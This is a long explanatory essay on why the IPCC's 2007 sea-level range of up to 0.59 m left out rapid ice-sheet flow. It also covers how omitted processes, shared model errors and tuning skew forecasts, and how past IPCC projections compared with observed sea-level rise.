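Reporters were waiting to see whether the IPCC would change its 2001 projection of sea-level rise, which TerraDaily's *Climate Scientists Set To Serve Up A Slab Of Bad News* gave as 0.09 to 0.88 m by 2100. When the new range had an upper limit of 0.59 m, several concluded that the outlook had improved. One writer, quoted by Grist, credited the IPCC with lowering the upper limit by understanding some of the uncertainties better.

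The two upper ends measure different things. The table takes away the differences one at a time, using Rahmstorf's figures.

| Step | Upper end (cm) |
|---|---|
| 2001 range as published | 88 |
| Without the extra allowance for land ice | 70 |
| For 2095 instead of 2100 | 65 |
| As a 90% range instead of a 95% range | 62 |
| 2007 range as published | 59 |

Differences in definition account for 26 of the 29 cm. Rahmstorf mentions further technical differences without calculating their size, so the remaining 3 cm may not reflect a change in what scientists expected either.

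The largest step is the 18 cm allowance for land ice, which covered errors in the computed surface mass balance and a small amount for ice flow that the 2001 report simply set at 10% of Greenland's computed loss. The report allowed nothing for faster flow in Antarctica and deliberately left out an instability of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet, which was judged very unlikely before 2100, so the old figure of 88 cm was not a worst case either.

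The IPCC's own draft had encouraged the misreading. *Draft Summary for Policymakers* (Alley, Berntsen and colleagues, 2006) described the projections as smaller than those of 2001 and referred to a "reduced upper bound", although it also said that the ranges excluded uncertainties in ice flow. Unlike the final table, the draft gave a central estimate for each scenario.

Governments went through this text in Paris at the end of January 2007. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's record of the meeting, *Summary report, 29 January* (2007), the German delegates warned that the comparison with 2001 could confuse the media. Governments added a sentence explaining that the midpoints of the new ranges were within 10% of the 2001 averages. At the United Kingdom's suggestion, they also added that the models did not include the full effects of changes in ice flow, and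 agreed to make this clear in the table itself, which is where the label came from.

Richard Alley, a glaciologist and one of the drafters, was still correcting the misreading in October. In his testimony to the US Congress, *Changes in Arctic Ice With Special Focus on Greenland and Sea Level*, Alley (2007) warned that a "naïve comparison" of the two reports' tables might lead a reader to think that the uncertainty had shrunk. The published range had narrowed, but according to Rahmstorf, ice flow looked more uncertain in 2007 than in 2001, and the IPCC had therefore moved it out of the range and into the text.

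### The German proposal

Rahmstorf, a member of the German delegation in Paris, also objected to the ice-flow term that the IPCC had kept. The estimates for thermal expansion and glaciers had proper error ranges, but the ice-flow term assumed that flow would stay constant for a century, which he thought had no scientific basis. Its error range of ±0.35 mm a year covers only the uncertainty in measurements of past losses, not how much the flow might change. The IPCC combined everything into one range, so readers could no longer separate a guess from much better estimates, a mistake Rahmstorf considered elementary.

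The German delegation therefore proposed removing the constant from the table and explaining in the text that ice flow would add 3 cm by 2095 at the 1993–2003 rate, but that the rate was bound to change and the true figure could be 10 cm, 20 cm or more. No other delegation supported this. The IPCC's authors gave among their reasons against it that they could not recalculate the ranges quickly. Rahmstorf could not work out the effect on the 59 cm upper end under A1FI himself. A rough estimate, assuming independent and symmetrical errors, is that it would have dropped by about 4 cm.

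The proposal would have made the table's contents much clearer. It would also have lowered the numbers, so anyone who copied them without the label would have had a range with an upper end of about 0.55 m. The token amount for ice flow was confusing, but removing it would have helped only readers who also read the text.

### Why the authors gave no number

In 2001 the IPCC expected the ice sheets to grow slightly over the century, because extra snowfall would outweigh extra melting and the ice's flow would change little. Observations soon contradicted this. Jakobshavn Isbræ and the glaciers behind Larsen B sped up after losing their floating ice, and Pine Island Glacier sped up as far as 150 km inland within a few years. By 2007 both ice sheets were very likely losing mass.

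The models could not reproduce these changes because they lacked the processes that caused them. In a list of key uncertainties, the IPCC wrote that "models do not yet exist" for important processes that could rapidly increase discharge. Gregory's slides list some of the missing models, including continental ones with ice streams and ice shelves, and any that connected melting under the shelves to the wider ocean.

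The available studies disagreed. In one, researchers reduced the friction at the front of a simulated Pine Island Glacier. The ice sped up at once, but the effect faded over a few decades as the glacier settled into a new steady state. This result was the basis for the assumption that recent losses might die away. But the researchers had reduced the friction only once. If the real glacier's grounding line kept retreating, friction would keep falling and the loss would continue, and nobody could reliably simulate that process.

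Greenland's contribution was also hard to project. One study suggested that meltwater running down to the bed could make the ice slide faster and add as much as 0.2 m to sea level by 2100. Other researchers had found no seasonal changes in the speed of Jakobshavn Isbræ, even though there is plenty of meltwater there.

The new observations explain why the IPCC authors had become less sure, but they could have responded in other ways than by giving no estimate. In *The rapid disintegration of projections*, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) interviewed people involved and studied IPCC documents to find out why no estimate was given. The IPCC authors they interviewed agreed that the new observations were the main cause, but O'Reilly and colleagues argue that the way the IPCC had organised the work made the uncertainty harder to handle.

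The 2007 report had new writing teams and a new chapter structure. Sea level had its own chapter in 2001, but the 2007 report covered ice in chapter 4, observed sea-level change in chapter 5, and projections in chapter 10. As a result, the experts on the latest ice observations were often on different teams from the people responsible for the projections. Each team also had much other work. Alley's chapter on snow and ice alone drew over 1,000 comments from expert reviewers.

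It is hard to tell from interviews how much the organisation mattered, since nobody can rerun the assessment with the old chapter structure. Michael Oppenheimer was also not neutral, since he was a lead author of several IPCC reports and had publicly criticised this one in 2007. The best evidence that the outcome was a choice comes from a separate IPCC working group, which covered the impacts of climate change in the same assessment. With much the same science available, that group published a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea-level rise and stated its confidence in it.

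### Should the IPCC have published a range anyway?

O'Reilly reports in *Assessing Assessments* that many people involved called the authors brave for leaving the ice sheets out, while others considered it a serious error.

The argument for withholding a number is that the IPCC assesses published research and does not carry out its own. Its 2007 report stated that "a basis in published literature is lacking" for the full effects of ice flow. Any range the authors gave would have been their own invention, but it would have carried the IPCC's authority. They also could not tell whether the recent ice losses would grow or fade.

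In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had hidden the more extreme possibilities. They wrote that policymakers anchor on the numbers in a summary, and that the caveats are often cryptic or missing. They thought the IPCC could have explored the uncertainty without ice-sheet models, for example by extrapolating from past sea-level change or formally asking experts for estimates.

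They compared the problem to early projections of ozone loss. From 1974, chemists based these projections on reactions between gases. Some scientists worried about other kinds of reaction, but most researchers discounted these and almost no model included them. In 1985 researchers reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, and explaining it turned out to require the missing reactions.

Several of the IPCC's authors rejected the criticism in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (Solomon, Alley and colleagues, 2008), saying that Oppenheimer and colleagues had made misleading statements. According to Skeptical Science, a website about climate research, they argued that the report had openly stated that there was no consensus on how large the rapid ice losses might be. The later interviews by O'Reilly and colleagues support them on one point, that they had not forced a consensus on the ice sheets,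 since nobody interviewed mentioned pressure to agree.

O'Reilly and colleagues allow that the IPCC authors may have been right not to force a consensus, but suggest that they could have published the range of possible numbers and made their disagreement plain. The IPCC had already shown widely differing estimates together for climate sensitivity, the warming that a given rise in carbon dioxide eventually causes. The climate scientist Judith Curry, in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, also wanted the IPCC to present the full range of plausible scenarios, including back-of-the-envelope ones. She criticized the 2001 report for overconfidence and the 2007 report for not explaining clearly what had changed since.

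The IPCC had fairly strong reasons to withhold an estimate for ice flow, but the same reasons counted against publishing a total. If it could not put an upper limit on ice flow, it could not put one on sea-level rise. The IPCC admitted this in the text, yet printed a table whose highest number was 0.59 m. That table also included 3.5 cm of rise from ice flow, so the IPCC had not avoided choosing a number for it.

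A published spread would have had no probabilities attached, so readers could have picked whichever end suited them, and its highest figures would have come from the weakest evidence. But it would have put the disagreement where readers could see it. *A new view on sea level rise* (Rahmstorf, 2010) later described the 2007 projection as 18 to 59 cm "plus an unspecified amount" from the ice sheets, which is accurate but hard to use when designing a sea wall.

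Carbon Commentary's *The 2007 IPCC synthesis report* (2007) quotes the final volume of the assessment, published that November, warning that the ice sheets might add more to sea level than the models projected, possibly within a century. The IPCC still gave no best estimate or upper bound for sea-level rise. A port authority planning for a bad case could find 0.59 m in the table and up to 0.2 m more in the text, but had to choose any higher figure itself.

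## How does leaving out a process bias a forecast?

A port authority that built for the 0.59 m in the IPCC's 2007 table was betting that rapid changes in ice flow would add nothing. To see what such a bet can cost, write the sea-level rise that actually happens as

Y = M + D

Here M is the rise from the processes in the model, and D is the extra effect, positive or negative, of everything the model omits. Anyone who uses M alone to forecast Y is treating D as zero, even if they only meant that D is unknown.

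The forecast is then wrong, on average, by E[D], the probability-weighted average of D's possible values. The forecast is too low on average if E[D] is positive and too high if it is negative. D combines the effects of all the omitted processes, so its sign depends on whether those that speed up ice loss outweigh those that slow it down.

### An invented example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model projects sea-level rise by 2100 as a normal distribution with a mean of 0.60 m and a standard deviation of 0.15 m. The model omits one process that has a 10% chance of operating this century and would add 0.50 m if it did.

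| | Model alone | With the omitted process |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 m | 0.65 m |
| Median | 0.60 m | 0.62 m |
| 95th percentile | 0.85 m | 1.10 m |
| Chance of more than 1 m | 0.4% | 7.8% |

Including the process raises the mean by 5 cm, which is 10% of 0.50 m. The median rises by only about 2 cm, because the process does nothing in nine cases out of ten. The upper tail changes far more: sea-level rise of more than 1 m becomes about twenty times as likely, and nearly all of that chance comes from cases in which the process operates. An engineer who accepts a 1% chance that the sea will exceed the design level would choose 0.95 m from the model alone, but would need 1.29 m with the process included.

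The example assumes that the process is equally likely whatever the model predicts. But warming could well raise both M and the chance of the process, since a hotter century expands the ocean more and puts more strain on the ice shelves. In the extreme case, the process would operate only when M is in its top tenth. The mean would still be 0.65 m and the median would go back to 0.60 m, but the 95th percentile would rise to 1.35 m.

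A forecast can also have the right mean and a badly wrong tail. Suppose the model omits a second process that always lowers the rise by 5 cm. The two omissions now cancel on average, so the model's mean of 0.60 m is correct. Its median is only 3 cm too high, but the true chance of passing 1 m is still about 6.4%, compared with the model's estimate of 0.4%. Checking that a model is unbiased on average is therefore not enough to show that its upper percentiles are reliable.

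### Why the forecast usually looks accurate

In this example, the omitted process does not occur in 90% of centuries, and in those centuries the model performs as well as intended. Suppose someone starts with even odds that the process exists. After a century without it, the probability that it exists should fall only from 50% to about 47%, because a quiet century was likely either way.

Real records are much shorter than a century, and there is only one ocean to observe. If the process cannot start until an ice shelf has gone or a glacier has retreated into deeper water, observations from the decades before that cannot test for it. A good match between past projections and tide-gauge records is evidence about M, but weak evidence about a D that has not yet appeared.

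### Why more models do not help

Climate scientists often average several models to reduce the effect of any one model's errors. This works when the errors differ, because some models come out too high and others too low, but it doesn't reduce an error that all the models share. Adding twenty more models without the omitted process would give a more precise value for M but wouldn't change D.

In *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2009) measured how much averaging 23 global climate models reduces error, by comparing simulated surface temperatures with observations of the present climate. As they added models, the error of the average levelled off at more than half the error of a typical single model. If the models' errors had been independent, it would have kept shrinking towards zero.

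For models whose errors are equally large and equally correlated, the standard formula is

error of the average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

where σ is the typical error of one model, ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two models, and N is the number of models. As N grows, the second term under the root vanishes and the error settles at σ√ρ. Take ρ = 0.25 as a round number. Five models then cut the error to 63% of a single model's, ten to 57% and 22 to 53%, while an infinite number would reach only 50%. With independent errors, 22 models would have cut it to 21%.

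Knutti and colleagues found something close to this. Most of the improvement from averaging came from the first five models, and adding more than ten brought almost no further gain. Averaging also reduced the largest errors less effectively than the small ones, which suggests that many models misrepresent the same processes. They could measure these errors only by comparing the models with temperature records, which don't yet exist for 2100. Their evidence comes from climate models, but ice-sheet models could share errors for similar reasons, since they often use the same maps of the bed and the same simplified equations for ice flow.

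Leaving out a process can also make an ensemble's spread too narrow. In the invented example, the model's standard deviation is 0.15 m, but the standard deviation of the true outcome is 0.21 m, because D varies as well as M. An ensemble without the omitted process can measure only the 0.15 m. *When precision exceeds fidelity* (2026), a study of flawed simulators, derives how an error common to a family of models shifts the family's average, and notes that the spread is "blind" to the shift. Part of the shared error can still affect the spread if some models react to it more strongly than others, but the width of the spread does not show how far the average has moved.

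The spread of an ensemble also depends on which modelling groups took part and what they submitted. According to Knutti and colleagues, most groups submit only the best version of their model, so an ensemble collects best estimates and rarely includes extreme behaviour. In the ensemble they studied, the range of warming by 2100 looked wider under two lower-emission scenarios than under the highest one because fewer groups had run the highest.

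One response is to treat each credible model as possibly correct instead of averaging them, as Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio propose. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) discusses their proposal and describes combining climate models into a single projection as an unresolved problem. Their approach preserves disagreements between models, but it can't help with a process that none of the models contains.

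### How an instability widens and skews the range

The invented example used a bell curve for M and a fixed jump for D. Ice on a bed that deepens inland does not behave so neatly, because small differences in its retreat grow. Robel, Seroussi and Roe (2019), in *Marine ice sheet instability amplifies and skews uncertainty in projections*, worked out what this does to a forecast, beginning with a glacier reduced to one equation:

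dL/dt = P × L/h − γ × h^(β−1) + η

L is the distance from the top of the glacier to the grounding line, and h is the ice thickness at the grounding line. The first term is the gain from snowfall P. The second is the loss of ice into the sea, where γ represents how easily the ice flows and β is the exponent on thickness in the flow formula, set to Schoof's value of 4.75. The last term, η, is the ocean's effect, which varies randomly from year to year.

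They ran this equation 10,000 times for each type of bed, with different random ocean variations in each run. On a bed that rises inland, the runs stayed close together and spread evenly to both sides. On a bed that deepens inland, every run retreated, and the gaps between the runs grew exponentially. A steeper bed or a larger β made the gaps grow faster.

The spread of runs also became skewed towards greater ice loss. A run that retreated a little further had thicker ice at its grounding line, so it lost ice faster and pulled away from the rest. No matching mechanism held back the runs that lagged. Robel and colleagues showed that a retreating ensemble skews towards greater ice loss when β is above 3 and towards smaller loss when β is below 3. In Schoof's formula β is 4.75 or 3.5, depending on the friction law, so the skew is towards greater loss in both cases.

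To test whether this holds for a realistic glacier, they simulated Thwaites 500 times in a full ice-sheet model. The runs had the same starting point and the same average melting under the ice shelf, 80 m a year at the depth where melting is fastest. They differed only in the random variation around that average, which was less than 2% of it and tended to persist for about ten years. During the fastest retreat, the runs still differed by about 20 cm of sea-level rise, half the median loss at that point. When the variations persisted for about 30 years, the spread reached about 40 cm.

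Uncertainty about the average melt rate had an even stronger effect. In another 500 runs, the melt rate was constant within each run but varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 5 m a year. There was a period of several centuries when some of the simulated glaciers had disappeared completely while others had lost almost no ice.

These simulations are not projections for 2100, because they included no warming trend and their fastest retreat came centuries in. The skew also reversed near the end as more runs ran out of ice to lose, partly because the model covered only Thwaites and its retreat could not spread to neighbouring glaciers. The shape of the error still carries over to real projections. A model whose grounding line barely responds to the ocean will produce a range that is too narrow and too symmetrical, even if its median is about right. So will a model that includes the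 instability but receives only smooth, average ocean conditions as input.

### A simple Antarctic model without cliff collapse

In *Assessing the Impact of Retreat Mechanisms*, Ruckert, Shaffer and colleagues (2017) tried to estimate the size of D for one omission. Their model treats Antarctica as a single round ice sheet with one average grounding line. It can roughly reproduce marine ice-sheet instability, but it omits cliff collapse and the break-up of ice shelves by meltwater. Models this simple are common in flood-risk studies because they run in seconds.

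The team fitted the model to estimates of Antarctic ice volume at four times: the last interglacial (a warm period about 120,000 years ago), the peak of the last ice age, 6,000 years ago, and the satellite era. The fitted model matched the estimates reasonably well for the three cooler periods. For the last interglacial, when the world was about 2 °C warmer than now, it gave an average Antarctic contribution to sea level of 2.9 m, about 1 m (26%) less than the geological estimate.

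For 2100 under very high emissions, the simple model, which left out cliff collapse, gave a mean of 0.09 m. A more detailed model that included it (DeConto and Pollard, 2016) gave means of 0.64 m or 1.05 m, depending on which evidence about ancient sea levels was used to fit it. The simple model agreed much better with earlier model-based projections, whose medians were within 3 to 5 cm of its own. Those projections also left out cliff collapse, so they would have agreed with the simple model whether or not cliff collapse matters.

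It is unclear how much of the gap comes from leaving out cliff collapse. The low result for the last interglacial is only suggestive, since the model's mean falls well inside the geological range of 1.8 to 6.0 m. The simple model also lacks separate basins, which Ruckert and colleagues say could explain the shortfall too. With 13 settings and four data points, many different versions of the model would have matched the data. The comparison for 2100 is between two models, and the later version of the cliff model described above has a median of only 0.34 m. A cleaner test, which the team recommends, would be to fit the same model twice, once with cliff collapse and once without.

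### Holding a setting fixed

A model can include a process and still miss most of its effect on the forecast if the modeller fixes it at a single value. Lee, Haran and colleagues (2019) studied this in *A Fast Particle-Based Approach for Calibrating a 3-D Model*, using an Antarctic model that includes cliff collapse. They picked out 11 settings that strongly affect the result but that present-day observations hardly constrain, including the melt rate under ice shelves, the slipperiness of the bed, the speed of bedrock rebound and the maximum speed of cliff retreat.

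Detailed ice-sheet models are slow, so researchers often vary a few settings and fix the others at an expert's best estimate. Lee and colleagues reproduced this shortcut by varying three settings and fixing eight. They then developed a faster method that let them vary all 11. Both versions had to match evidence from past warm periods, the last ice age and today.

The shortcut gave projections that Lee and colleagues call "much lower and overconfident". Under very high emissions, the 99th percentile for Antarctica's contribution by 2300 was 6.5 m with the shortcut and 13.1 m with all 11 settings free. They also report that freeing the settings raised the risk in the upper tail by a factor of 74 in 2100 and 65 in 2300. The 2300 figure appears to mean that a rise with a 1% chance under the shortcut had a 65% chance with all settings free, which fits with the central projection of 7.9 m when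 all settings were free.

Fixing settings at their best estimates can shift the centre of a projected range as well as narrow it, because the ice does not respond in proportion to each setting. An ice sheet with thresholds can lose little ice when every setting is at its best estimate and a great deal when two or three are somewhat worse. With eight settings fixed, the model runs leave out most of those combinations.

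Some of the difference may arise because the three-setting version ran on an emulator, while the 11-setting version used the ice-sheet model itself. But the emulator matched the model fairly well, so it probably doesn't account for a doubling of the 99th percentile. The model also used grid cells 80 km across, far coarser than in most Antarctic studies.

A modeller who lets a setting vary must decide how far it can go. Lee and colleagues first allowed cliffs to retreat at up to 12 km a year, about the speed seen at major Greenland glaciers, and the 95% range for 2300 was 1.2 to 12.4 m. When they allowed much faster cliff retreat and widened the limits on the other settings, the range became 0.7 to 21.0 m. They warn that limits this wide may allow physically unrealistic behaviour. The top of the range therefore depends heavily on limits the modeller chose before running the model.

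### Omissions that make a forecast too high

The rock beneath an ice sheet can slow its retreat, so a model that treats the rock as fixed may forecast too much sea-level rise. The weight of the ice pushes the bed down, and when the ice thins, the bed slowly rises again. The water at the grounding line becomes shallower, so the ice there is thinner and flows out more slowly. By Schoof's formula, if the bed rises by 30 m where the water was 600 m deep, the flow across an unbuttressed grounding line falls by about 22%. The shrinking ice sheet also exerts a weaker gravitational pull on the surrounding ocean, which lowers the sea around Antarctica a little further. Gomez, Pollard and Holland (2015) described this stabilising effect in *Sea-level feedback lowers projections of future Antarctic Ice-Sheet mass loss*.

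Many projections treat the bed beneath the ice as rigid or assume it rebounds over thousands of years. But under parts of West Antarctica, the mantle is hot and soft enough to respond within decades. Gomez, Yousefi and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of realistic 3D mantle viscosity on Antarctica's contribution*, combined a map of mantle viscosity with an ice-sheet model. Under low emissions, realistic uplift reduced West Antarctica's contribution to sea level by up to 40% by 2500, compared with a rigid bed. The effect could begin as early as the end of this century, but most of it came later.

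Under very high emissions with cliff collapse, leaving out bedrock uplift had the opposite effect. The ice retreated too fast for the rising bed to protect it, and the rising seabed pushed water out of the emptied basins into the rest of the ocean, which added 15%, or 0.8 m, to sea-level rise by 2500. The sign of D for bedrock uplift therefore depended on the emissions and on whether the model also included cliff collapse, so modellers can't always estimate the effect of each missing process separately and add up the results.

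Van Calcar, Bernales and colleagues (2025), in *Bedrock uplift reduces Antarctic sea-level contribution over next centuries*, ran a different ice-sheet model, without cliff collapse, and found that uplift lowered Antarctica's contribution to sea level in every case. With the softer of their two mantle versions, the reduction by 2500 was 16 to 23% under low emissions and 12 to 17% under high emissions. Uplift delayed grounding-line retreat by 50 to 130 years under low emissions, but only 20 to 30 years under high emissions.

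In tests, the simplified bedrock models that many ice-sheet modellers use reduced the contribution to sea-level rise by only 2 to 5%. A list of the processes in such a model would include bedrock uplift, even though the model leaves out most of its effect.

### When tuning hides the gap

Modellers tune, or calibrate, a model by adjusting uncertain settings until it matches observations. If a process is missing, tuning can compensate by exaggerating another process. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a glacier loses 10 km³ of ice a year, 6 through melting by the ocean and 4 through seawater that gets under the grounded ice. A model that omits the seawater under the ice can still match the total if the modeller makes the ice more sensitive to ocean melting, until that melting alone removes 10 km³ a year.

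The model now fits the present perfectly. Then the water warms and the true rate of melting doubles to 12 km³ a year. If the loss from seawater under the ice triples to 12 km³, the glacier loses 24 km³ a year, but the tuned model gives 20. If the glacier has meanwhile retreated to steeper ground where seawater can't get in, it loses only 12 km³, and the model still gives 20. Leaving out the seawater can therefore make the forecast too low or too high, and neither error is visible in the fit to today's data. If another modeller later adds the seawater without redoing the tuning, the model counts that loss twice.

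Researchers in other fields have demonstrated the effect with artificial data, where they know the right answer. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) generated data from a model of blood flow and fitted a simpler model that lacked one of its parts. The larger the missing part, the further the fitted value of another setting moved from the truth. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (2020) reports a similar problem in models of heart cells, where ignoring the missing structure made the fitted settings look falsely certain and produced confident but wrong predictions. Adding a statistical term for the model's error helped in some cases, but in others the predictions were best without it.

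Tuning sometimes exposes a gap in a model, when no group of settings fits everything at once. *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (2026) reports such a trade-off in tests of an atmospheric model. Some of the best new settings greatly improved the model's balance of sunlight and outgoing heat but made its error in average rainfall about one and a half times as large, which a modeller who checked only the heat balance would have missed.

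Ice-sheet modellers often have few independent measurements to check their models against. Van Calcar and colleagues tuned their model by adjusting the friction at the bed and the ocean temperature over 10,000 simulated years, until the simulated ice sheet matched the real one's present shape and stopped changing. But the real ice sheet is already losing ice along the Amundsen Sea, so settings that hold it steady must make the ice there too stable. Van Calcar and colleagues acknowledge that their model therefore underestimates future losses in that region. Under today's climate, their tuned ice sheet barely changes, whereas in simulations that begin with the observed losses, the grounding line in that region retreats by 45 km over 500 years.

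## Have past sea-level projections been too low?

The IPCC has published sea-level projections since 1990, so researchers can now compare the early ones with what happened. Sea level rose faster than in the 1996 and 2001 projections, but more slowly than in the 1990 projection. The 2013 projections have roughly matched observations so far. However, a projection can get the total rise right even when the contributions it adds up are wrong, and the 1996 figure for the ice sheets was much too low.

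The table gives the main comparisons as global average rates of sea-level rise. Because the rise is speeding up and the comparisons cover different periods, the table can't show whether the projections improved.

| IPCC report | Period | Projected or modelled (mm a year) | Observed (mm a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | about 30 years from the early 1990s | just under 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 2001 | 1993–2006 | under 2 | 3.3 |
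| 2007 (models run over the past) | 1961–2003 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 2013 | 2007–2022 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

### The 2001 projection

The largest shortfall was in the IPCC's 2001 report. *Recent Climate Observations Compared to Projections* (Rahmstorf, Cazenave and colleagues, 2007) compared the report's projections, which start in 1990, with later measurements. Satellites showed sea level rising by 3.3 ± 0.4 mm a year from 1993 to 2006, and tide gauges gave a slightly lower rate, but the IPCC's best estimate was less than 2 mm a year. The observed rise followed the top edge of the IPCC's range, which included an extra allowance for errors in the land-ice estimates. The modellers could not have adjusted their models to fit these measurements, because global sea-level data for the period were not yet available.

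Most of the gap must have causes other than the missing ice processes. Rahmstorf and colleagues found that thermal expansion and melting glaciers outside the polar regions contributed most to the rapid rise. According to the IPCC (2007), the two ice sheets together added only about 0.4 mm a year from 1993 to 2003. The gap was at least 1.3 mm a year, so even leaving the ice sheets out entirely would explain only about a third of it.

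The team also warned that 16 years was a short overlap, and that natural climate swings could have caused much of the discrepancy. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave later extended the comparison in *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (2012). The Potsdam Institute's announcement, *Projected sea-level rise may be underestimated*, reported that sea level had risen 3.2 mm a year, compared with a projected 2 mm. The researchers thought a temporary burst of ice loss was unlikely to explain the gap, because the rate of rise closely followed global temperature. This strengthens the evidence that the projections were too low, although many of the data were the same as in the first comparison.

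### Models run over the past

For its 2007 report, the IPCC also compared model runs of past decades with measurements. For 1961–2003, the modelled causes of sea-level rise added up to 1.2 mm a year, while tide gauges showed 1.8 mm. This gap does not necessarily mean the models were too low, because the IPCC's estimates of expansion, glacier melt and ice-sheet loss from observations came to only 1.1 ± 0.5 mm a year. A model that matched those estimates exactly would have left a similar gap. Either researchers had missed a cause or some of the measurements were wrong.

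The comparison did not test the ice-sheet models either, because the IPCC evidently used measurements for the ice sheets in both the modelled and observed columns of its table. The modelled rates are 0.5 mm a year for thermal expansion and 0.5 mm for glaciers. Adding the measured ice-sheet losses, 0.05 mm for Greenland and 0.14 mm for Antarctica, gives the table's total of 1.2 mm.

For 1993–2003, when satellite measurements were available, the measured contributions to sea-level rise added up to 2.8 mm a year. The observed rise was 3.1 mm a year, and the difference was well within the margin of error. Church, Monselesan and colleagues (2013) reported in *Evaluating the ability of process based models to project sea-level change* that models had become significantly better at reproducing the observed rise.

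### Errors that partly cancelled

The IPCC's 1996 projection has been tested over the longest period. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* reports that Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues compared it with three decades of satellite data. The IPCC had projected a rise of almost 8 cm over 30 years, and the sea rose about 9 cm. Törnqvist was "quite amazed" at how good the projection was, considering how crude the models were.

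The IPCC underestimated the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by more than 2 cm. Its projection of the total rise was only about 1 cm too low, so its estimates of the other contributions together must have been about 1 cm too high. Scientists at the time knew little about how warm ocean water could destabilise Antarctic ice from below, and Greenland's ice has also flowed into the sea faster than they expected.

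The errors may not keep cancelling, because they can grow at different rates. If both doubled, the total would be 2 cm too low, but if only the ice-sheet error doubled, it would be 3 cm too low. The good match over 30 years is therefore evidence that scientists understood the overall response to warming fairly well, but it is little evidence that they treated ice correctly.

A sea-level projection can be too high even if it includes hardly any ice-sheet loss, as the IPCC's 1990 report shows. The report assumed that the major ice sheets would stay stable throughout the 21st century. In 2008, Roger Pielke Jr. compared the first three IPCC reports with observations and found that sea level had risen faster than two of them projected, but less than the median projection of the 1990 report. The 1990 report also projected somewhat too much warming, partly because people emitted less greenhouse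 gas than it assumed. This extra warming probably more than offset the missing ice loss in the sea-level projection.

By 2013 the IPCC had added some rapid ice-sheet changes to its projections. In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo, Malagón-Santos and colleagues (2026) checked these projections region by region against satellite data for 2007–2022. Winds and currents can raise or lower the sea in one place for years, so the team first filtered out as much of this natural variation as it could. The 90% confidence intervals of the projections and observations then overlapped across 96% of the ocean area, though overlap is a fairly lenient test of agreement.

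The projections tended to be too high for the part of the rise that comes from melting ice and other water added to the ocean. They averaged 2.3 mm a year, compared with 1.8 mm in the observations. The 1996 projection, however, was too low for the ice sheets. The observed parts in this study add up to only about 2.5 mm a year, while the observed total is 3.7 mm. With a third of the rise unaccounted for, it's hard to be sure which of the projected parts were wrong.

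### "Erring on the side of least drama"

Some researchers think the shortfalls reflect scientists' habits as well as gaps in their knowledge. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, so they underestimate more often than they overestimate. Three of them, Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer, had also studied how the IPCC came to leave rapid ice loss out of its 2007 range.

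Besides the comparisons by Rahmstorf and Pielke, Brysse and colleagues cite two reviews from 2009. A committee of the US National Research Council found that IPCC projections of emissions, temperature and sea level might have been too low. In *The Copenhagen Diagnosis*, an international group of scientists put sea-level rise over the previous 15 years at 3.4 mm a year, about 80% above earlier IPCC projections. They also reported that Arctic summer sea ice was shrinking much faster than in the climate models. On hurricanes, Brysse and colleagues found that the IPCC's statements differed little from those of another expert group.

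Brysse and colleagues consider political pressure as one possible cause. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole formed, and conservative newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman then said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough.

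They don't think politics is the main cause, because the IPCC draws its authors from many countries and the pattern is older than most of the attacks. They point instead to the value scientists place on restraint. For example, scientists usually set statistical tests to guard more strictly against false alarms than against missed effects. Many geologists showed similar caution in a dispute with no obvious political stakes when they resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too spectacular.

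James Hansen, then a NASA climate scientist, had made a related charge six years earlier in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (Hansen, 2007). He describes a court case in which a lawyer asked him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed with his claim that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. He could not think of one on the spot, though in private conversations and emails he had sensed deep concern among the relevant scientists.

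Hansen suspected that scientists were holding back about ice sheets, though he admitted that he could not see how to prove it. He called this the "John Mercer effect", after the glaciologist who warned in 1978 about West Antarctica. He recalled that the scientists who called Mercer's paper alarmist had seemed more authoritative, and he believed that those who urged caution did better at getting research money. The US Department of Energy had reversed a decision to fund Hansen's group after he published a paper on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels. He accepted caution from the IPCC, but he wanted the US National Academy of Sciences to publish a separate, plainly written study.

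### Habit or missing physics?

The evidence for a general bias comes from only a few independent cases. Brysse and colleagues cite reviews that rely largely on the same years of sea-level data and the same few IPCC reports. They treat *The Copenhagen Diagnosis* as independent of the 2007 comparison by Rahmstorf and colleagues, though they acknowledge that the data overlap substantially. Hansen also co-wrote that comparison. Pielke's result is weak evidence by itself, because if each report were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least two out of three would be too low half the time.

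Brysse and colleagues' choice of cases also matters. They acknowledge that they cover a small share of all climate projections, chosen from topics prominent in public debate. They also count the omission of greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost in the IPCC's projections as a sign of bias, though nobody had checked the effect of that omission against what happened. They grant that "only time will tell" whether the 2007 sea-level range was too low.

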